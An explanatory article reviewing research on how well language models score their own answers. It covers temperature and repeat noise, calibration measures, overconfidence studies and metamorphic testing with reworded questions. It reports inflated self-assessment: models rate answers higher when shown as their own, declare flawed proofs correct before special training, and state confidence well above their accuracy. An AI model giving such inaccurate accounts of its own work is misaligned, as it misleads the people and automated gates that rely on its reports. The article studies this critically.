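# How reliable are the scores a language model gives its own answers, and what score consistency across equivalent questions reveals

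## What it means for a model to score its own answer

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. It can write an answer to a question, and it can also grade an answer if given a grading scale. A *self-score* is the grade a model gives its own answer. Developers use self-scores to choose among several drafts and to decide when a draft needs more work. Both uses assume that better answers get higher scores.

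### One complete case

In *A Statistical Analysis of LLMs' Self-Evaluation Using Proverbs*, Sonoda and Srinivasan (2024) had four language models explain proverbs and then grade the explanations. One question was what "the early bird catches the worm" means.

A *prompt* is the text a user sends to a model. The first prompt in this procedure contains a standing instruction to write five short sentences with no further explanation, followed by the question. The model then writes its answers. In one of its answers, ChatGPT wrote that the phrase means "being proactive and taking early action leads to success".

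The second prompt asks the model to rate the accuracy of an answer with an integer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 10 (completely accurate). It then gives the question and one of the answers, and ends with the word "Score:". The model continues the text, and the likely continuation is a number. ChatGPT wrote 9. The researchers did the same for every answer, so each question yielded five answers and five scores.

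The model generates the 9 as text, through the same process that produced the word "proactive", and has no separate way to measure the answer. The second prompt also doesn't contain a correct explanation of the proverb for comparison. The model has to use what it has learned about the proverb both to answer and to grade, so a misunderstanding that spoils the answer may well spoil the grade too.

The second prompt also leaves out who wrote the answer. Some other procedures include this, such as the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where the prompt labels the answer as one the model gave earlier. Authorship can affect the score a good deal. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented identical answers to six models, once as the model's own and once as the user's.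 Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence score. They call this *ownership bias*.

### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a routine called the decoder picks one token. The model adds that token to the text and starts the next step.

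The decoder can simply take the most probable token. More often it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the draw favours the front-runner. If token *i* has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising the temperature shifts probability from the most likely token to the others. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If these tokens are the scores 9, 8, 10 and 7, and the model is about to write one of them after "Score:", their calculation gives the probabilities below. The last column, calculated from those probabilities, is the chance that two independent runs of the same prompt end in different scores.

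| Temperature | Score 9 | Score 8 | Score 10 | Score 7 | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.68 |

At temperature 1, the two runs usually give different scores, even though the question, answer and model are the same. A single self-score is therefore one draw from a distribution. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) define it this way in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, where the model, instruction and scale fix the distribution and each request draws a score from it. The variation between draws with the same model, text and prompt is *repeat noise*.

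The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software usually takes the most probable token every time at that setting. Sonoda and Srinivasan generated answers at temperature 0.7 and scores at 0, so the five answers to a question could differ while the scoring of each stayed about as steady as the settings allow.

Even at temperature 0, identical requests can produce different output. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that temperature and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

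The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on traffic, can change that order. When two tokens are almost tied, the last digits determine which one ranks higher. After the engineers installed routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) reports that workflows in which one model grades another's text often assume that temperature 0 already guarantees identical output.

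A bare integer score is less likely to change than a long text, because only a near tie, such as between 8 and 9, can change it. The score is more likely to change if the model first reasons for several paragraphs, because one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

Some models released since 2025 do not let users lower the sampling temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as ignoring any temperature the user sets. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes an error message showing that only the default value of 1 is accepted. Researchers using such models have to measure repeat noise because they cannot turn it off.

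Researchers can isolate the noise in the scoring by rerunning only the second prompt, with the old answer in it. If they rerun both prompts, the model produces a new answer and a new score, and the score may change because the answer did.

### Three numbers that look alike

The 9 for the early-bird answer is a *quality score*, a rating whose meaning depends on the criterion in the prompt (here accuracy, elsewhere perhaps helpfulness or style). It differs from a *stated probability* that the answer is correct, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model had answered only that the proverb "is about being early". A probability of 90% might be reasonable because the answer is probably not wrong, but the quality score might be only 5 because the explanation is thin.

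Researchers obtain the probability in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used three: they asked the model whether an answer was correct and read off the probability of the token "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into numbers from 0 to 1. Some scores are ratios rather than probabilities. *Score × Decoder* (2026) defines a self-verification score as the model's probability for a tick divided by its probability for a cross. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 8, which means that the tick is eight times as likely as the cross, not that the answer rates 8 out of 10.

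Researchers also check the two kinds of number differently. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them should be correct. *Calibration* is the agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A quality score such as 8 out of 10 can't be checked by counting correct answers, so researchers compare it with a *reference score*, which is a score for the same answer from an independent source, usually human raters.

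A model can also score text it didn't write. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or compares texts, whoever wrote them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general scheme: a judge takes in one or more texts, a criterion and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result such as a score or a ranking, possibly with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Developers use judges to compare models, supply feedback during training and label data.

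*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) describes a typical judge. The researchers could not afford qualified human graders for all the solutions in their test, so they used GPT-4o. Its prompt contained the problem, a correct solution and the solution to be graded. They had GPT-4o score each solution three times and averaged the scores.

Self-scoring is the special case of judging in which a model grades its own answer, usually without the correct solution in the prompt. Good results for judges may not carry over to self-scoring, because a judge may favour its own output over equally good output from other models (*self-bias*), and because grading is harder without the solution.

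### Why people use self-scores

The scores a model gives its own answers are appealing mainly because they need no answer key. A program can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer against a key, but there is no such key for an essay, a piece of advice or the proof of an open problem. Even knowing the final result does little to help check a mathematical proof, because a proof can reach the right conclusion through a faulty step.

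In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a proof, list the problems it finds in it, and score it 1, 0.5 or 0. A 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 means fatally flawed. On a set of olympiad problems, they ran 32 attempts per problem and kept the proof with the highest self-score. These proofs were clearly better than the average attempt, although the team measured this with its own verifier, a model trained to grade proofs, rather than with a panel of mathematicians.

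The model's self-scores became useful only after special training. Before that, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore changed the training reward, giving a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the quality of the self-assessment. The self-assessment earned the most when its score matched the verifier's and the problems it listed were real. An ordinary chat model asked to score its answer from 1 to 10 may have had no comparable training.

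Another reason to have a model score its own answers is that human graders are slow and expensive, while a second prompt takes seconds and needs no second model. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model writes several solutions to a problem and checks each one, and the researchers combine these checks with a majority vote to choose the final answer. Chehbouni and colleagues treat the low cost of automated grading in general, and its ability to handle large volumes, as assumptions that still need examination. They argue that people have adopted it before there is enough evidence that the grades are any good.

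### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high shows 72 every time a 70-kilogram person steps on it. The scale has perfect *reliability* because it gives the same result whenever someone repeats the measurement under conditions that should not affect it. But it lacks *validity*, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues, using terms from measurement theory, describe random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

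Taking more readings reduces only random error. The average of a thousand weighings on this scale is still 72. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's essay grades more stable but no more accurate. Two models whose essay rankings matched human scores equally closely disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, because one was consistently much more severe than the other.

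A consistency check tests reliability by repeating a measurement and comparing the results. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) covers repeated runs of one model and agreement between different models. Another check is to reword the question without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes.

None of these checks can establish validity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and to change it when an edit alters that quality. They compare a judge that meets only the first requirement to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Consistency checks test only that first requirement. A model that gave every answer an 8 would pass all of them but be useless as a grader.

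Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one. If a model gives 9 and 4 to two equally good answers, at least one score is off by 2.5 points or more, whatever the correct score is. We can know this without an answer key. However, the gap does not show which score is wrong, and the argument fails if the answers are not equally good.

We can ask whether a model's self-scores are right and, where no answer key exists, whether differences between its scores on equivalent questions can show that they are wrong.

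## How well self-scores match the truth

To check self-scores against the truth, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They can't grade quality with an answer key, so most of the direct evidence is about models' stated probabilities that their answers are correct, not quality scores.

### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states 90% confidence in every answer, but only six answers are correct.

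The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that each span ten percentage points. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and they average these differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

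Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b* and $N$ is the total. All ten answers in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{6 \times 0.1^2 + 4 \times 0.9^2}{10} = 0.33$$

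Almost all of this comes from the four wrong answers, because squaring makes confident mistakes expensive.

The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

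The measures can disagree sharply, as two other ways of scoring the same ten answers show:

| Scores for the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% for the six correct, 85% for the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The scores in the second row are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. The scores in the third row have the worst ECE, but a developer could use them to pick out every correct answer.

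### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

The early results were mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with showing that models can express calibrated confidence with a suitable prompt. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained to follow instructions were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers read it from token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

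One reason for the excess is the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. They tested a smaller and a larger version of each of three open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, mainly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For each question, they inserted each of the four options as the answer, first in the assistant's turn and then in the user's, and asked the model how confident it was in that answer. The model's "own" answer was therefore often one it would not have chosen, and three of the four were wrong.

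Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn across all six models and all three methods of measuring it. The table shows the averages, with the last column covering *base models*, which have been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions.

| Method | Extra confidence, assistant's turn (points) | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | ECE, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
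| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| One of seven phrases | 26.8 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

The averages hide large differences between models. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the gap was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 for the larger Qwen model.

The problem is visible even without an answer key. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and from about 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn.

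Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less confident in an answer when it appeared in the user's turn than when it appeared in their own, even though language models tend to agree with their users. They suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own generation process, and so treats an answer in its own turn as one it had grounds to produce. The experiment shows that position affects confidence but doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't measure self-bias, because the answer was identical in both positions.

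The effect also appeared outside multiple choice. The average gap was 10 to 20 points, depending on the method, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It was 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and 8 to 20 points on MMLU questions asked without the answer options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8 to 22 points on MMLU, so the bias isn't confined to small open models.

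#### Where the miscalibration comes from

Developers turn a base model into a chat model through *instruction tuning*, which trains it further to respond to requests. They also add a *chat template*, a set of markers that label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. To separate the effects of the tuning and the template, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with tuned models, and ran the tuned ones with and without the template.

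The first measure of confidence came from the models' probabilities for the letters A to D. Tuning without the template raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19, which means the models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely, although accuracy itself rose by 3.7 points. Adding the template raised the average ECE to 0.22 and accuracy by about one more point.

Tuning also increases the average calibration error when the prompt asks for confidence explicitly, but the base models' error is already large. Their ECE was 0.39 for percentages and 0.34 for phrases.

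Rewards may be one reason that later training damages calibration. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the models which supply rewards during training often give higher rewards to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. But later training doesn't have to damage calibration. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found in *Thinking Out Loud* that training on worked reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence, and so can reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

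#### Moving the answer to the user's turn

The proposed remedy is based on the experiment and requires no retraining. The developer copies the model's answer into a new prompt as if the user had supplied it, then asks how likely it is to be correct. As the table shows, this lowered the average ECE by 10 to 26 points, and with the seven phrases the tuned models did better than the base models.

The remaining errors are large, between 0.19 and 0.43. The main test also makes the remedy look somewhat better than it is, because three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so lowering confidence in every answer will reduce the ECE. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the ECE also fell by 8 to 14 points on GSM8K, where the model judged a single answer to each problem.

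Developers who want less inflated scores have good reason to use the remedy, but there is much less evidence that it helps tell good answers from bad ones, which is necessary for choosing among drafts. The study reports ECE and Brier scores but no AUROC, and its plots show no clear separation between confidence in correct answers and confidence in wrong ones.

### How much information a self-report carries

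A score can be too high and still be informative. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models grade students' answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. Each model decided whether an answer met one item of the marking scheme and rated its confidence in that decision from 1 to 10. This confidence rating is the self-score, because it applies to the model's decision rather than the student's work.

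The self-reports had an average ECE of 0.166, lower than that of two alternatives. *Self-consistency*, which asks the model for its verdict five times and uses the majority's share as the confidence, had an average ECE of 0.229 and cost five times as much to run. The token probability of the "yes" or "no" that the model wrote had an average ECE of 0.235.

Self-consistency did badly because the models usually repeated their verdicts, including wrong ones. All five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases, which puts the average confidence at about 97%, but only 69% to 78% of the verdicts were correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, also found repeated mistakes on trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash gave nine wrong answers, and for four of them, three further attempts all produced the same wrong answer.

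The grading study supports self-reports less than its ECE figures suggest, because the self-reports' AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.64. With the larger models, token probabilities ranked the verdicts slightly better than self-reports did on two of the three datasets. A school that wanted to accept verdicts automatically with at most 10% errors could use the larger models' self-reports to accept 31% of the verdicts on one set of short science answers, but only 4% on long chemistry answers.

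Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026) found an even weaker result in *Grad Detect*. They prompted eleven models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to judge their own correctness. The models were right in 49% to 54% of cases, while guessing would be right in 50%, since half of the cases were correct. These judgments were a baseline for the detector of false answers they built, which uses a model's internal gradients, a measure of how sensitive the output is to each parameter. The detector reached 73% to 78% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

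The models judged their answers correct in about 78% of cases. Even a model whose self-judgments were 54% accurate could have judged its correct answers to be correct only 8 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, for example 82% against 74%, so its "yes" is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

But in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of question much more informative. They also used TriviaQA and asked seven open models whether an answer was true, but recorded the probability of the token "True". That probability had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.89. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which appears in both studies, had an AUROC of 0.83 here and 0.56 for self-assessment in *Grad Detect*.

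The form of the answer probably accounts for much of this difference. A written "yes" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%, but the probabilities can be used to rank the answers. The prompts also differed, and the two teams may not have used the same version of the model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Cao and colleagues improved the ranking further by showing the model its own alternatives. They sample several more answers to the same question and group those that mean the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" when the question is where the Eiffel Tower is. They then list the groups as options in a multiple-choice question and add "None of the above". The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the option containing the original answer. With eight extra answers, the AUROC rose to between 0.92 and 0.94 for all seven models. Asking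 about one answer in isolation had therefore left a good deal of usable information unused. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Why scores near the top separate answers poorly

Self-scores tend to bunch together. In the grading study, 86% of the self-reports and token probabilities were above 0.8. Bunching limits the AUROC even when a model never scores a wrong answer above a right one.

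Suppose a model scores 100 answers, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. It gives a 9 to 54 of the correct answers and a 10 to the other six. It gives a 9 to 36 of the wrong answers and an 8 to the other four. No wrong answer scores above a correct one, but the chance that a random correct answer and a random wrong one both have a 9 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The correct answer scores higher in the remaining 19% of pairs, so the AUROC, which counts ties as half, is 0.19 + 0.81/2 = 0.595. This is close to what Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured.

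The practical consequences are clearest in Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They studied systems that act on an answer if its score exceeds a threshold and otherwise send it to a person. A small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a passage in the prompt, and got 81% right. The researchers then compared several kinds of score:

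| Score | ECE | AUROC | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score written with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Same model, asked in a separate call | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Classifier trained on the text (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

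The last two columns give the share of answers a system could accept while keeping the accepted set at or above the stated accuracy. The self-score has one of the best ECEs, but no threshold on it would produce a set of accepted answers that was at least 90% correct.

The self-score took only eight values across all 10,705 answers, so a threshold could only accept or reject answers in large blocks. This bunching also explains the low expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between scores and accuracy. If 81% of answers are correct and nearly every score is close to 81%, the gap is small whether or not the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

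A formula that splits the Brier score into three parts makes this precise. Let $p_k$ be one of the score values, $n_k$ the number of answers with that score, $o_k$ the share of them that are correct, and $\bar{o}$ the share correct overall:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

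The last part depends only on the fraction of answers that are correct. Resolution is high when some scores go with mostly correct answers and others with mostly wrong ones. For the ten answers that all scored 90%, the parts are 0.09, 0 and 0.24, which gives the 0.33 calculated above. Resolution is 0 because all ten answers have the same score.

Alves and Vermeersch found that the self-score had a calibration error of 0.006 and a resolution of 0.012, so it was accurate on average but nearly uninformative. The classifier on the internal state had a calibration error of 0.07 and a resolution of 0.064. Its scores were too low, but a standard rescaling, which raises or lowers scores without changing their order, cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. Such rescaling can't help the self-score much, because answers with the same score still have the same score afterwards.

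Unlike the self-score, the classifier had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of answers with known correctness. On six sets of questions it had not seen in training, the share of answers that could be accepted at 95% accuracy using the classifier fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. Using the self-score, the share was still zero. A 2-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to larger models' self-scores, so the result shows how a low ECE can mislead, not how well self-scores work in general.

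A model's scores can also rank its answers reasonably well but be too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that the stated probabilities of a model that predicts events ranked its forecasts about as well as a classifier using its internal state, with an AUROC near 0.76 for both. But stated probabilities above 0.5 were too high. Forecasts stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. Rescaling the probabilities could correct most of that error.

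Scores bunch partly because language models strongly prefer to write certain numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) addresses this by weighting each possible digit by its token probability. In the temperature example in the previous section, the most likely score at temperature 1 is 9, but the weighted average of the four possible scores is 8.90. Another answer that also received a 9 might have an average of 8.6, which would break the tie. In the paper's tests, the gain was a modest 2.3 points on a measure of how accuracy improves as a system sets aside the least confident answers.

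### Results on newer models

Newer models do better on some tests, but not consistently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations or spatial puzzles, and others were nearly impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. A model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

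Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest. Its confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%. Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when it stated a higher number.

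A better prompt can reduce overconfidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) asked models whether texts were faithful to their sources and how confident they were in their verdicts. With a plain scoring guide, the five newest models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9% to 13%. GPT-4o, from 2024, had an ECE of 8%, so the newer models were no better calibrated by default.

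Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before deciding. The ECE fell for all ten models tested, to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.1% for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. The additions reduced the accuracy of older models by 1.8 points on average but raised that of newer ones by 0.7. The models were judging texts written by people or other systems, so ownership bias didn't affect the results.

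Hsiao also found that stated confidence agreed more and more closely with human ratings across successive GPT models, while the agreement of a method based on token probabilities fluctuated. Claude models have never returned token probabilities and Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.0 Pro, so only stated confidence is available for many new models. Comparisons between the two also depend on how token probability is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. In the automation study, token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when the researchers averaged over the answer itself and 0.64 when they included everything else the model wrote.

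A high score can also mostly reflect a particular model's tendency to give high scores. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol but stated only 89%, so ranking the models by confidence would wrongly place Gemini above Claude.

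Errors can be much larger on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. The model then worked on them for up to three weeks. Across the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.51.

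The model made these estimates before attempting the conjectures, so they are forecasts, not scores for finished answers. It also kept only conjectures to which it gave at least a 50% chance, which favours overconfidence because the selection picks up many whose difficulty it underestimated. Even so, the estimates were useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, though with only nine successes, that difference is uncertain.

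The best figures for recent models come from easy questions. Meyer and colleagues gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. They found an AUROC of about 0.94 and an ECE of 0.05 for Sonnet, and an AUROC of about 0.96 and an ECE of 0.03 for Flash. Sonnet made only eight errors and Flash nine, so a few different answers could have changed these results considerably.

Some of the apparent errors in that study were mistakes in the answer key. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. The researchers checked every answer marked wrong, corrected the marking of four for DeepSeek and three for Claude, and dropped one disputed question. They didn't check the answers marked correct, so any mistakes in the models' favour remained. A correct answer marked wrong makes a model look overconfident,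 and as models improve, such answers may make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

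## Why equivalent questions should receive equal scores

Software testers faced the problem of missing answer keys long before language models existed. They usually check a program by comparing its output with the correct one, but for some programs nobody knows the correct output. Testers call a source of correct outputs a *test oracle*, and the lack of one the *oracle problem*.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose outputs are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Suppose it reports that the shortest route from *c* to *a* has length 34. In a large network, that figure is hard to check. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from *a* to *c* must have the same length. The tester therefore swaps the start and the destination and runs the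 program again. If the two lengths differ, the program has a fault, although the tester still doesn't know the right length.

A rule that links the outputs for related inputs is a *metamorphic relation*, and testing with such rules is *metamorphic testing*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule as an implication:

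$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here $f$ is the program, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two inputs. If the relation $R_i$ holds between the inputs, the relation $R_o$ must hold between the outputs. For a language model, $R_i$ might be "one text is a paraphrase of the other" and $R_o$ "the model gives the same answer to both". GPT-4 broke this rule in a test by Cho and colleagues, answering that one sentence followed from another in the paraphrased version but not in the original.

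Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, used the same idea to find gaps in a model's knowledge. They asked ChatGPT who had "written the lyrics" of a patriotic song and then who was its "lyricist", and it named two different people, both wrong. They treat such contradictions as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. For GPT-4, checking for contradictions identified wrong answers better than chance on all six question sets they tried.

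In their proverb study, Sonoda and Srinivasan applied the rule to scores by assuming that if two questions should get similar answers but their scores differ significantly, at least one of the scores is wrong.

### The argument and its weak points

Suppose a model answers "What does 'a stitch in time saves nine' mean?" and gives its answer a 9. It then answers "What is the meaning of 'a stitch in time saves nine'?" and gives that answer a 3. The case for a scoring error has four premises:

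1. The two questions mean the same.
2. The two answers are equally good.
3. A sound scorer gives equally good answers equal scores.
4. The scores differ.

A gap between the scores therefore shows that at least one score is wrong or that one of the premises is false. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes a similar point about stated probabilities. If a model's probabilities contradict each other, either its beliefs are incoherent or the measurement method distorts them.

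Two questions can look equivalent without being so. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give the example of a speaker who says "My car has four wheels". This implies that the speaker owns a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. A model asked whether the speaker owns a car is therefore right to change its answer when the wording changes.

Equivalent questions have the same correct answer, but the model may answer one correctly and another incorrectly. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o a sentence saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which features glaciers form. The model had to answer from that sentence alone or write "unknown". It correctly wrote "unknown", but wrote "cirque" after they added some spaces to the text. If the model had then scored "unknown" 9 and "cirque"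 2, the gap would have been a sign of good scoring.

Researchers who compare a model's confidence in different answers have to estimate how much those answers differ in quality. One test in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing confidence only across prompts that led to the same answer.

Whether two answers are equally good also depends on the criterion. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) requires an LLM judge to give a text the same score when only its layout changes. That is reasonable for accuracy, but Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that formatting can matter when scoring professionalism. Similarly, an extra relevant detail can lower an answer's score for concision and raise its score for coverage.

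Matta and colleagues use probability theory to derive the requirement of equal scores for stated probabilities. If two questions are equivalent and so are their answers, both answers are right or both are wrong, so they must have the same probability of being right. This ideal is demanding, because someone who doesn't realise that two sayings mean the same thing can reasonably be surer about one than the other. Quality scores should be equal even then, because they are meant to measure the answer itself rather than what the scorer knows.

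The two scores may also differ because of repeat noise. In that case, at least one score is still wrong, but the rewording isn't the cause. Xia and colleagues, like Ludwick and Hsiao, therefore count a difference as a failure only when it exceeds a small tolerance.

### How large the error must be

Let $v$ be the true quality of both answers, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the errors in their scores $s$ and $s'$:

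$$s = v + e, \qquad s' = v + e'$$

Subtracting one score from the other removes the unknown $v$:

$$|s - s'| = |e - e'| \le |e| + |e'| \le 2\max(|e|, |e'|)$$

The larger error is therefore at least half the gap. For scores of 9 and 3, the gap is 6, so one score must be off by at least 3 points. The table shows the errors for several possible values of the true quality.

| True quality of both answers | Error in the score of 9 | Error in the score of 3 | Larger error |
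|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The larger error is smallest when the true quality lies exactly halfway between the scores. The gap doesn't show which row applies.

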